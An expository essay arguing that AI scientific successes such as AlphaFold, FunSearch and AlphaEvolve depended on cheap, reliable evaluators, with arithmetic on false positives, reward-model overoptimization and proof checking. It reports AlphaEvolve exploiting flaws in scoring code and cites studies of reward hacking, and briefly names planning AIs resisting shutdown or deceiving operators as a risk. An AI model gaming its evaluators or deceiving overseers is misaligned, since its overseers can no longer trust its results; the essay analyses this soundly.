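# Cheap, reliable evaluators as the shared precondition of AI scientific successes

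## The argument and the terms it uses

Some of the best-known scientific results from artificial intelligence came from systems that pursue no goals in the world. Google DeepMind built three such systems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, FunSearch wrote short programs that produced new mathematical constructions, and GNoME predicted hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals. Each went beyond what human specialists had managed. None of them decided what to study, booked laboratory time or acted on its findings.

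AI risk researchers disagree about what these successes prove. Some take them as evidence that a machine can do advanced science without planning towards outcomes. Others reply that each system relied on a fast, reliable method of scoring answers that people had built beforehand, and that much research has no such method.

The disagreement matters because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that plan. If a system chooses actions for their effects, resisting shutdown or deceiving its operators may serve whatever goal it has. If science doesn't need such systems, society could get the discoveries without that danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, and argues that neither generating hypotheses nor designing good experiments requires human-like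 agency. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have so far tried the inference methods behind this proposal only on small theories in particular domains. Much of the evidence that science can do without planning systems must therefore come from existing systems, especially AlphaFold.

*Engineering the future*, an AI policy essay from Keep The Future Human, makes a political case for a similar view. It argues that AI need not replace physicists and biologists, since they already exist, and that narrow, controllable tools would give people nearly everything they want from AI. It concedes that some cures would arrive later with this approach.

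### Planning and agents

Critics cite AlphaFold against the claim that highly capable cognition must involve choosing actions or plans by their predicted outcomes. This can be called the *consequentialism claim*, though it is unrelated to the moral theory of consequentialism. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the underlying idea in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*. A consequentialist reasoner takes an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. Yudkowsky later debated with the researcher Richard Ngo how far the claim holds for science.

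The Arbital article is more cautious than the claim. It argues that linking actions to consequences is close to what makes an AI useful, and that optimising anything hard enough may produce an internal planner, much as natural selection produced humans. It does not call the search for alternatives hopeless. A single clear counterexample would therefore refute the word "must", but not the weaker position that avoiding planning is possible and sacrifices a lot of usefulness.

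In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists classifying proteins among the tasks that seem not to need planning, "at least at current levels of performance", and designing and running successful experiments among those where planning looks very useful. People have often predicted that a machine will need the same ability humans use to do a task, but Carlsmith thinks those predictions have a poor record.

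An *agentic* system chooses and revises its own sequence of actions to reach a goal, using what it observes on the way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes one example, a research assistant called Co-Scientist. It breaks a scientist's goal into steps, runs several sub-agents in parallel to propose and criticise hypotheses, and corrects errors as it goes. A *non-agentic* system maps an input to an output, or searches a space that people fixed in advance, without choosing actions in the world to bring about an outcome. AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein sequence and predicts its structure. Google DeepMind now builds both kinds, and an essay by its researcher Pushmeet Kohli discusses systems ranging from AlphaFold and GNoME to open-ended, agentic ones that generate their own hypotheses.

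Others use the term "agent" differently. Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but it is non-agentic on the definition above because it improves computer programs against a score that its users supply. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree along three dimensions: the range of actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier that only learns to match the probabilities in its data.

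A chess program changes nothing outside the board, so it is non-agentic in the sense used here. Yet Arbital describes a program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist within its narrow domain, and Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as a planner. A system can therefore be non-agentic and still plan internally, so showing that AlphaFold pursues no goals in the world does not show that such systems do no internal planning.

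### What an evaluator does

An *evaluator* is any procedure that takes a candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict, such as a computer program, a proof checker, a comparison with a database, a simulator, a laboratory experiment, or a human or AI judge. An evaluator is *cheap* if it can score very many candidates in the time and budget available. It is *reliable* if the answers it scores highly are good, even when a search is optimizing for high scores. This last condition is hard to meet because a score that tracks quality well among ordinary candidates can stop doing so once a search optimizes for it.

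Researchers use evaluators for three purposes. During training, they use an evaluator to score the model's output, by comparing it with a known answer or in some other way, and adjust the model accordingly. AlphaFold learned this way from protein structures that biologists had already measured. During a search, they use an evaluator to choose which candidates to keep. AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps its highest-scoring programs and derives new ones from them. At the end, they use an evaluator to judge the finished result, which is called *validation* when it means testing a candidate against reality.

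These purposes place very different demands on the evaluator. Training and search may use it millions of times, validation only once or a few times. A laboratory experiment that takes three months can settle whether a finished drug candidate works, but it cannot guide a search through a million candidates. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction for materials, where AlphaEvolve's top scorers are "leads, not final results", because someone still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it in the laboratory. Mistakes in validation are also more serious than mistakes in search. If the evaluator inside a search passes some bad candidates, validation can catch them later with extra work, but no later step catches validation's own mistakes.

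### Generate-and-test

Sudoku shows on a small scale how an evaluator drives a search. The player must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. To check a full grid one looks for repeated digits in 27 groups of nine cells, which takes a person a minute or two and a computer about a millionth of a second. Finding the right grid takes much longer. A program can still attack the puzzle without any insight into it:

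1. Fill the blank cells at random, leaving the printed digits alone.
2. Count the repeats.
3. Change a cell and count again.
4. Keep the change if the count went down, and return to step 3 until the count is zero.

This is *generate-and-test*: a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and proposes again.

The loop needs more than a fast check. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 blanks, and there are $9^{51}$, or about $5 \times 10^{48}$, ways to fill them. A computer that checked a billion grids a second would need more than $10^{32}$ years to check them all. The count of repeats makes the search feasible because it ranks the wrong grids and so gives the program a direction in which to move. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the player wants. A grid with two repeats can still differ from the solution in dozens of cells, and a program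 that accepts only improvements can get stuck there, so practical solvers sometimes accept a worse grid or start again. The count can therefore mislead the program during the search, but a count of zero proves that the grid is a solution.

This loop keeps what scored well and varies it, which is roughly how natural selection works. Arbital calls such processes "pseudoconsequentialist" because they behave in some ways as if they aimed at an outcome, although they contain no explicit forecast of it.

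### When the method suits a problem

Two people who have worked on AI systems have written down when they expect this kind of method to succeed. One is Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for the work on AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, named three features of a suitable problem:

- a massive combinatorial search space, meaning that the possible answers are combinations of parts and far too numerous to try one by one;
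- a clear objective function, or metric, to optimise against;
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

His standard example of the first feature is the board game Go, which has about $10^{170}$ possible positions. A neural network learns from the data or the simulator which regions of the space are worth searching, and the objective then guides the search within them. In sudoku, the network would make better guesses than random ones, and the objective would count the repeats. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a later interview (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), gives winning as the objective for a game and the lowest free energy as a possible objective for a physical system. Hassabis presents the three features there as a test for the techniques "we have today". He also hopes to simulate a whole cell on a computer, so that scientists could explore in the simulation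 and save the laboratory for validation.

The other list is about training. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, starts from the observation that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

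Wei's *verifier's law* holds that developers can train AI for a task more easily the more readily its answers can be checked, in direct proportion, and that AI will solve every task which is both solvable and easy to verify. More exactly, he ties trainability to five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
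3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check correlates with the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Packing eleven equal-sized hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon, a problem of the sort AlphaEvolve works on, has all five. The same measurement, the size of the outer hexagon, also guides the search and determines how good the result is once a program has confirmed that the pieces fit.

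Wei offers as evidence that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare AI systems are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence a good deal, because tasks that are hard to verify seldom become popular benchmarks, whether or not AI could do them. The mechanism he proposes is more persuasive. A neural network learns from repeated small corrections, and a fast, accurate check supplies more of them in the same time.

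Both lists require people to define success before the machine starts, many attempts using few resources, and an accurate score. Hassabis covers the second requirement with the word "efficient", and Wei with speed and scale. In a November 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly wrote that a machine can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Only Hassabis also asks for a vast search space and data, because he is choosing scientific problems, and a problem with a small search space would not need AI.

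The lists also differ in scope, since Hassabis describes a model that guides a search, while Wei's law covers the training of any AI, agentic or not. A coding agent, for example, plans, runs its program, reads the error messages and tries again. Developers commonly train such agents on tasks where automatic tests can check whether the code works. If the law is right, agents should also succeed first where good evaluators exist, so AlphaFold's reliance on an evaluator does not by itself distinguish it from agents.

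Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work on it beforehand. For example, someone can write an answer key that makes a competition problem trivial to mark, or a thorough set of tests so that nobody has to check a program line by line.

### The argument in steps

The reply to those who cite AlphaFold, FunSearch and GNoME runs as follows.

1. Nearly every celebrated scientific result from a non-agentic system depended on a cheap, reliable evaluator.
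2. Much research has no such evaluator.
3. Building one is agentic work: somebody has to choose a course of action, try it, and revise it in the light of what happens.
4. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether research as a whole can do without agents.

The conclusion removes one piece of evidence against the consequentialism claim, but does not establish the claim. Someone could accept all four steps and still think, on other grounds, that a machine could do all of science without planning.

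Each step can fail separately. Step 1 is a historical claim, and it would be wrong if several of the famous results had evaluators that were slow or passed many bad candidates. Step 2 has some support from Hassabis, who says in the interview with Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". No metric in his list scores questions. But Step 2 could be true now and false later, if trained models become good at judging work that no program or measurement can score.

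Step 3 has two readings. The weaker is that the people who built the evaluators were acting as agents, which is true of nearly everything people do. The argument depends on the stronger reading, that no non-agentic system could do the same work, and Carlsmith urges caution about this type of prediction. A critic may also accept the stronger reading and propose that people keep building the evaluators while non-agentic tools do the searching, which is close to the division of labour that Keep The Future Human recommends. The dispute would then be about how much of the research people would have to keep doing themselves.

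Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 may not follow. Building evaluators might be a small part of research, so that results obtained with their help still cover most of it. Or agents might depend on cheap, reliable evaluators as heavily as AlphaFold did. Research without such evaluators would then be hard for every kind of machine, and its difficulty would not be evidence that it needs an agent.

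## How speed, cost and error rates decide what a search can find

The argument rests on evaluators being cheap and reliable. Some simple arithmetic shows how cheap and how reliable they have to be.

### How many candidates a search can score

Suppose a program takes ten seconds to check a candidate and runs on 1,000 computers. Together they score 8.64 million candidates a day. A laboratory that relies on a six-month assay (a measurement on a real sample) and can run 100 at a time scores 200 candidates a year, while the computers score nearly 16 million times as many. If one candidate in a million is good, the computers find eight or nine good ones a day on average, and the laboratory finds one every 5,000 years.

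Better guesses can make up for a slow test. If one in a hundred of a model's candidates were good, those 200 assays would find two good ones a year. Cheaper guesses would help much less. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) point out in *NOVA*, a mathematical study of automated discovery, that a budget $B$ pays for $B/(c+\tau)$ candidates, where $c$ is the cost of generating one and $\tau$ the cost of checking it. When checking costs far more than generating, cutting $c$ to zero barely increases the number of candidates.

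Speed also has diminishing returns, because a search keeps producing things it has already found. In one version of the *NOVA* model, the chance of generating the $k$-th easiest discovery is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. The number of candidates needed for $D$ different discoveries then grows as $D^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, making ten times as many discoveries takes a hundred times as many candidates. A different distribution would give a different growth rate.

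### Rare discoveries and false positives

Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are good. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of good candidates that the evaluator passes, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates that it passes. Then

$$\text{share of passes that are good} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Take the 1,000 computers again, with one good candidate in a million and an evaluator that never misses a good one ($t = 1$):

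| False-positive rate | Good passes a day | Bad passes a day | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6 | 8,640 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 8.6 | 8.6 | 50% |
| 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 100% |

If an evaluator wrongly passes one in 1,000 bad candidates, the laboratory would need 43 years to validate what it passes in a day. At one in a million, a day's passes fit into a single batch of assays, and about half of them are good. The false-positive rate has to be roughly as small as the share of good candidates, so searches for rarer discoveries need a lower rate.

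Missing good candidates does less harm than passing bad ones. If $t$ drops to one half while $f$ stays at zero, the search finds half as many good candidates, but everything it passes is still good.

False positives also limit the value of trying again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that when a language model keeps generating programs until one passes its tests, each further attempt adds to the risk that the program that passes is wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at ten times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models in the paper.

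A second test can help. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of drug discovery, describes research as a series of filters, each of which multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by $t/f$. Two filters with $t = 1$ and $f = 1/1{,}000$ would turn odds of one in a million into even odds. This works only if the second filter still rejects 999 in 1,000 of the bad candidates that passed the first, which it won't do if both tests miss the same flaws. Scannell and Bosley found cases where adding a test lowered the share of good candidates among those that passed, because the new test agreed closely with the earlier one and only weakly with the outcome that mattered.

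### Choosing the best of a noisy batch

Many evaluators return a number instead of a verdict, and the search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the evaluator adds independent normal noise with variance $s^2$. The scores then have variance $1+s^2$, so the best of $n$ candidates has an expected score of $z_n\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $z_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On average only a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of that score is true value, since true value contributes that fraction of the variance. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

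$$\frac{z_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, $z_n$ is about 3.24, so a perfect evaluator would pick a candidate about 3.24 standard deviations above average. With $s = 1$, the winner's expected true value falls to 2.29, about what a perfect evaluator would achieve with 55 candidates. With $s = 3$, it falls to 1.02, equivalent to a perfect evaluator choosing from about four.

A bigger search makes up for very little of this, because $z_n$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. With $s = 3$, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the expected true value from 1.02 to 1.54. It would take more than a trillion candidates to reach the 2.29 that the better evaluator gets from a thousand.

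Scannell and Bosley reached a similar conclusion about drugs. They measured the quality of a test by the correlation between its results and the eventual outcome. In the calculation above, this correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, or 0.71 for $s = 1$ and 0.32 for $s = 3$. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. A small loss of test quality could therefore have cancelled the gains from the much faster tools that chemists and biologists acquired. They offer this as one explanation of why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, but acknowledge that the decline in quality is a hypothesis.

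Still, under this kind of noise a larger search always helps a little. Chemists see this with docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search through 2.6 billion molecules with one through 7 million. The larger search produced better scores and, in the laboratory, more potent molecules. But the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

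### Errors that a search can find

Normal noise is a mild case because very large errors are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value much less so, the average falls back to that of an unselected candidate, because an extreme score is then almost always the result of one very large error.

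Kwa and colleagues also examined two language models that score answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, and the researchers doubt that this holds in practice.

In docking, a few very large scoring errors can fill the top of the ranking, especially when the library is large. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor. For more than 98 of the top 100, the program had used the wrong form of the molecule, with a hydrogen atom out of place, and so had scored it far too well. Beyond the top 100,000, such artifacts almost disappeared. In their worked example, one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that goes to the top of the list. A library of a million then contains 10 artifacts,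 so a chemist who tests the top 100 molecules wastes a tenth of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all 100 tests are wasted.

Lyu and colleagues propose not relying on the very highest scores. In their simulations of large libraries, taking 20 molecules from each of five bands between rank 1 and rank 1,000,000 cut the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The share of artifacts also varies from protein to protein. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes an earlier screen of 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme, in which over 96% of the 727 top scorers belonged to the chemically plausible class and most of the others were artifacts.

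Those molecules were already in the library rather than designed to exploit the program's flaws, and a large enough search reached them. Generate-and-test can make the problem worse, because it keeps candidates that benefit from a flaw and derives new ones from them, as happened when AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring programs. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

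Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for *reward models*, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected answers by the proxy's score, and watched what happened to the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score followed

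$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how hard the selection pushes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$ the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

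Independent normal noise cannot produce that fall, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage.

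Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed true values, that the best gain achievable with a proxy grows only as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the amount of selection, $d^2$ in the formula above. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results well, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Reliability therefore improves very slowly with more data. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

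The rise and fall also appears in more recent training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained with a cheap AI judge that graded every answer against a fixed list of criteria. A better judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks. On difficult medical questions, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29% to as much as 44%. On a set of research questions, the better judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the cheap judge's score kept improving. A constant bias, one fault of learned judges, would have lowered the better judge's scores throughout training but would not have made them start falling.

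### When accepted results feed the next round

Some systems train on the results they have accepted, so a false positive in one round can affect the next. Avestimehr and colleagues model this as a loop that generates candidates, checks them, stores those that pass and retrains the generator on the store. They prove that the loop will eventually find every valid result in a finite domain, and store nothing false, if four conditions hold:

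- it never loses a valid result it has stored;
- every undiscovered valid result keeps a sufficient chance of being generated;
- the evaluator accepts each valid result with at least some fixed probability;
- the evaluator has no false positives at all.

These conditions are sufficient, and a loop that breaks one of them may still succeed. The theorem also gives no time limit.

The paper then drops the last condition. Let $m$ be the probability that the generator produces a valid result it has not found before, and $u$ the probability that it produces an invalid one. When new finds are rare, the store gains about $uf$ false results for every $mt$ true ones. To keep the false share of new entries below $q$, the false-positive rate must stay below

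$$f^* = \frac{t\,m\,q}{u\,(1-q)}.$$

The earlier base-rate calculation also applies here, but the share of new, valid candidates now shrinks as the search succeeds. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, the evaluator accepts every valid one, and the researchers tolerate 10% false entries. While 1% of candidates are new and valid, the evaluator can accept at most about one in 450 invalid candidates. Once the easy results have been found and only 0.01% of candidates are new and valid, that limit falls to about one in 45,000. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap".

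If each round of retraining favours results already in the store, and nothing pulls the generator back towards its original distribution, the relative chance of producing an undiscovered result shrinks exponentially and the loop may never find it. Retraining also favours any false result in the store, so the generator produces it more and more often. Anchoring each update to the original distribution limits the distortion but does not remove the false result.

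The model assumes that the evaluator's errors on different candidates are independent, and it does not describe how a neural network learns. The trap also arises only if invalid candidates do not become rarer as new discoveries do, and in training they may well become rarer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a pass/fail evaluator that makes mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. In the paper's analysis, bad answers die out if the evaluator's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate, and take over if the true-positive rate is lower.

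*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on three families of models, using software tests that wrongly passed some faulty programs. The average share of false positives did not grow during training in any family, and in one it drifted down. However, close to half of the reward the tests gave in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand.

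That is encouraging for training on problems that a model already solves fairly often, but much less so for rare discoveries. In the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, the speed of improvement depends on the square of the share of good answers. When that share is one in a million, its square is one in a trillion, so the model improves, but extremely slowly.

### Partial credit

A pass/fail evaluator gives no guidance until something passes. If an answer must meet 14 requirements and a random attempt has an even chance of meeting each, someone who learns only whether an attempt met all 14 will need $2^{14}$, or 16,384, attempts on average. If the evaluator also shows which requirements were met, they can keep those parts and redo the rest one at a time, which takes about 28 attempts at an average of two per requirement. This reduction is why Wei's list includes a continuous reward, though it is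 usually smaller in practice because real requirements interact.

A pass/fail score can miss progress, as a small test from 2026 showed. A researcher asked 12 language models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment in which two programs argue over what digit an image shows. The programs take turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which sees only six pixels in all. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Until GPT-5, almost every attempt failed to get the whole experiment working, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years earlier.

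The test covered a single task, and nobody trained a model on the count, so it shows that a graded score can detect progress, but not that a search could have used that score. It also shows two limits of such a score. The earliest attempts were so far off that even the list of 14 could barely distinguish them. Some later attempts looked nearly right but omitted a minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate instead of compete and defeated the purpose of the experiment.

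## Exact checks by programs and proof checkers

The argument is best supported in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer exactly. Such an evaluator has a false-positive rate of zero or very close to it, and is often fast enough to score millions of candidates.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch's best-known discovery concerns the cap set problem. In this problem, each string of $n$ digits, all of them 0, 1 or 2, is a point in an $n$-dimensional grid. Three different points lie on a line if their digits add to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 00, 01 and 02 lie on a line, and so do 01, 10 and 22. A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In the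 card game Set, which is the four-dimensional version, each of the 81 cards is a point, and the largest collection without a "set" has 20 cards.

Any two points determine the third point on their line. To check a set, one therefore takes each pair, works out the third point and looks it up in the set. In two dimensions, {00, 01, 10, 11} has six pairs:

| Pair | Third point on the line | In the set? |
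|---|---|---|
| 00, 01 | 02 | no |
| 00, 10 | 20 | no |
| 00, 11 | 22 | no |
| 01, 10 | 22 | no |
| 01, 11 | 21 | no |
| 10, 11 | 12 | no |

So this is a cap set. Adding any of the grid's other five points would complete a line, because all five appear in the middle column.

FunSearch looks for a short program that ranks the points, and a second program turns the ranking into a set. The loop runs as follows:

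1. The researchers write the fixed program. It goes through all $3^n$ points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. They leave one function open, which assigns each point its priority.
2. A language model receives two earlier versions of the priority function, the better one last, and writes a new version.
3. The fixed program runs the new function and builds a set.
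4. The evaluator checks the set and returns its size. Functions that crash or take too long drop out.
5. The rest go into a database, from which FunSearch draws the next pair, favouring high scores. The database holds several separate populations, and from time to time the system replaces the worst half of them with copies of good programs from the others.

In two dimensions, no search is needed, because a function that gives every point the same priority is enough. If the fixed program takes tied points in numerical order, it accepts 00 and 01, rejects 02, accepts 10 and 11, and rejects the rest, which yields the set in the table. In eight dimensions, the same function yields the 256 points that contain no 2. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found a function that builds one with 512.

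There are 6,561 points in eight dimensions and more than $10^{770}$ ways to choose 512 of them. Checking one choice takes $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ look-ups, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The search needed this speed because an experiment typically used around a million samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512 points.

The evaluator's result also needs no separate validation. The researchers wanted a large cap set, and the score is the size of a set that the program has confirmed is a cap set. The check proves that a cap set of size 512 exists, though not that 512 is the maximum, and mathematicians can rely on that result without knowing how the language model arrived at the function.

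Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three things a problem needs for FunSearch to work well: an efficient evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program with one part that can be left for the model to write. Theorem proving is their example of a problem that doesn't qualify, because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first and third of these requirements. A user supplies a program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that gives one or more scores. The system builds a prompt from an earlier program, a few others as inspiration, and their scores. A language model returns edits, each containing a block of existing code and its replacement.

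The edited program goes through increasingly difficult tests and is dropped as soon as it does badly, so only promising programs reach the tests that take the most computation. The database keeps the highest scorers along with some lower-scoring programs that work differently, because a search that keeps only the highest scorers tends to get stuck.

FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, tested each for at most 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and test a program for hours on many processors, and it needs only thousands of samples. Its stronger language models make better guesses, so each evaluation can take longer. The evaluator must still run without a person, which Novikov and colleagues say puts tasks requiring manual experiments out of scope.

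AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022, had treated the same kind of search as a single-player game and reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2. It too relied on an exact check of each algorithm it found.

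That check is simple algebra. A method with 48 multiplications amounts to three tables of coefficients. Multiplying the tables out gives $16 \times 16 \times 16 = 4{,}096$ numbers, which must equal those that define matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved an optimisation program that searches for the coefficients, rather than writing them directly, and the score depended on how few multiplications that program could reach. The optimiser works with approximate numbers, so the evaluator rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers and then tests whether the method is exactly right, with no credit for a nearly correct one.

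AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The researchers could include only problems for which they could write a scoring program, so these rates apply only to that part of mathematics.

People soon improved on some of the results. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers. Another AlphaEvolve result concerned how many differences two sets of whole numbers can have when they have few sums. It raised a bound on the relevant exponent from 1.1446 to 1.1584. Within weeks Robert Gerbicz raised the bound to 1.1730 with a much larger construction, and Fan Zheng then raised it slightly further. Because the scores are exact, anyone can compute whether a new construction is better.

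### Loopholes in scoring programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, November 2025) reports a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in a blog post about the study that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding flaws in the scoring code. In one problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many corners at almost the same spot. If the evaluator tolerated a difference of $10^{-9}$, for example, distances of $10^{-12}$ and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ would count as equal,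 although one is three times the other.

The evaluator ran its program correctly, but the program did not quite express the geometric problem. Unlike the random noise described in the previous section, this error does not average out over repeated checks, because every repetition gives the same wrong result.

Tao recommends two fixes. One is to compute with exact numbers instead of rounded ones. The other is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each uncertain number with a range that certainly contains it. The evaluator then gives credit only for results that hold throughout the range.

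The researchers used a similar precaution for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width one. AlphaEvolve described a sofa's path by listing its positions at certain moments. If the evaluator had checked only those moments, a sofa could have passed through a wall in between. So the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best sofa known, which Joseph Gerver designed in 1992, and found new designs for a three-dimensional version of the problem.

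A cautious evaluator of this sort undervalues some good candidates, but this is usually acceptable because false passes do more harm. Loopholes in an evaluator are easier to find and fix in mathematics than in most other fields. A person who sees a polygon with all its corners bunched together knows at once that something has gone wrong, and can correct the program against an exact definition.

A sound evaluator didn't guarantee success. An exact score can rank candidates but give little help in finding better ones. On one problem related to the distribution of prime numbers, AlphaEvolve failed to use the number-theoretic structure, even when experts gave it hints. Tao suggests that the prompts may have been inadequate, or that evolutionary search is less suited to such problems.

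These scoring programs also check only finitely many cases. In some experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs meant to work for every size of a problem, and the evaluator tested them on several sizes. A pattern that holds for the first 20 sizes may fail for the 21st. Showing that it holds for every size requires a proof. For one such pattern, the researchers used two other Google DeepMind systems, one to find a proof in ordinary mathematical language and the other to turn it into a form a computer could check.

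### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with definitions and theorems from much of mathematics. A person, a search program or a language model can write a Lean proof, and may use commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands what they write into a proof in which every step is explicit, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that proof.

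The kernel applies a fixed set of rules. One rule, for example, allows the conclusion $Q$ from the two premises "$P$" and "if $P$ then $Q$". The kernel checks that both premises have proofs and that $P$ is the same in both. It doesn't assess whether the step is sensible or would seem plausible to an expert. If every step follows a rule, and each rule leads only from true statements to true statements, then the last line of the proof is true whenever the axioms are.

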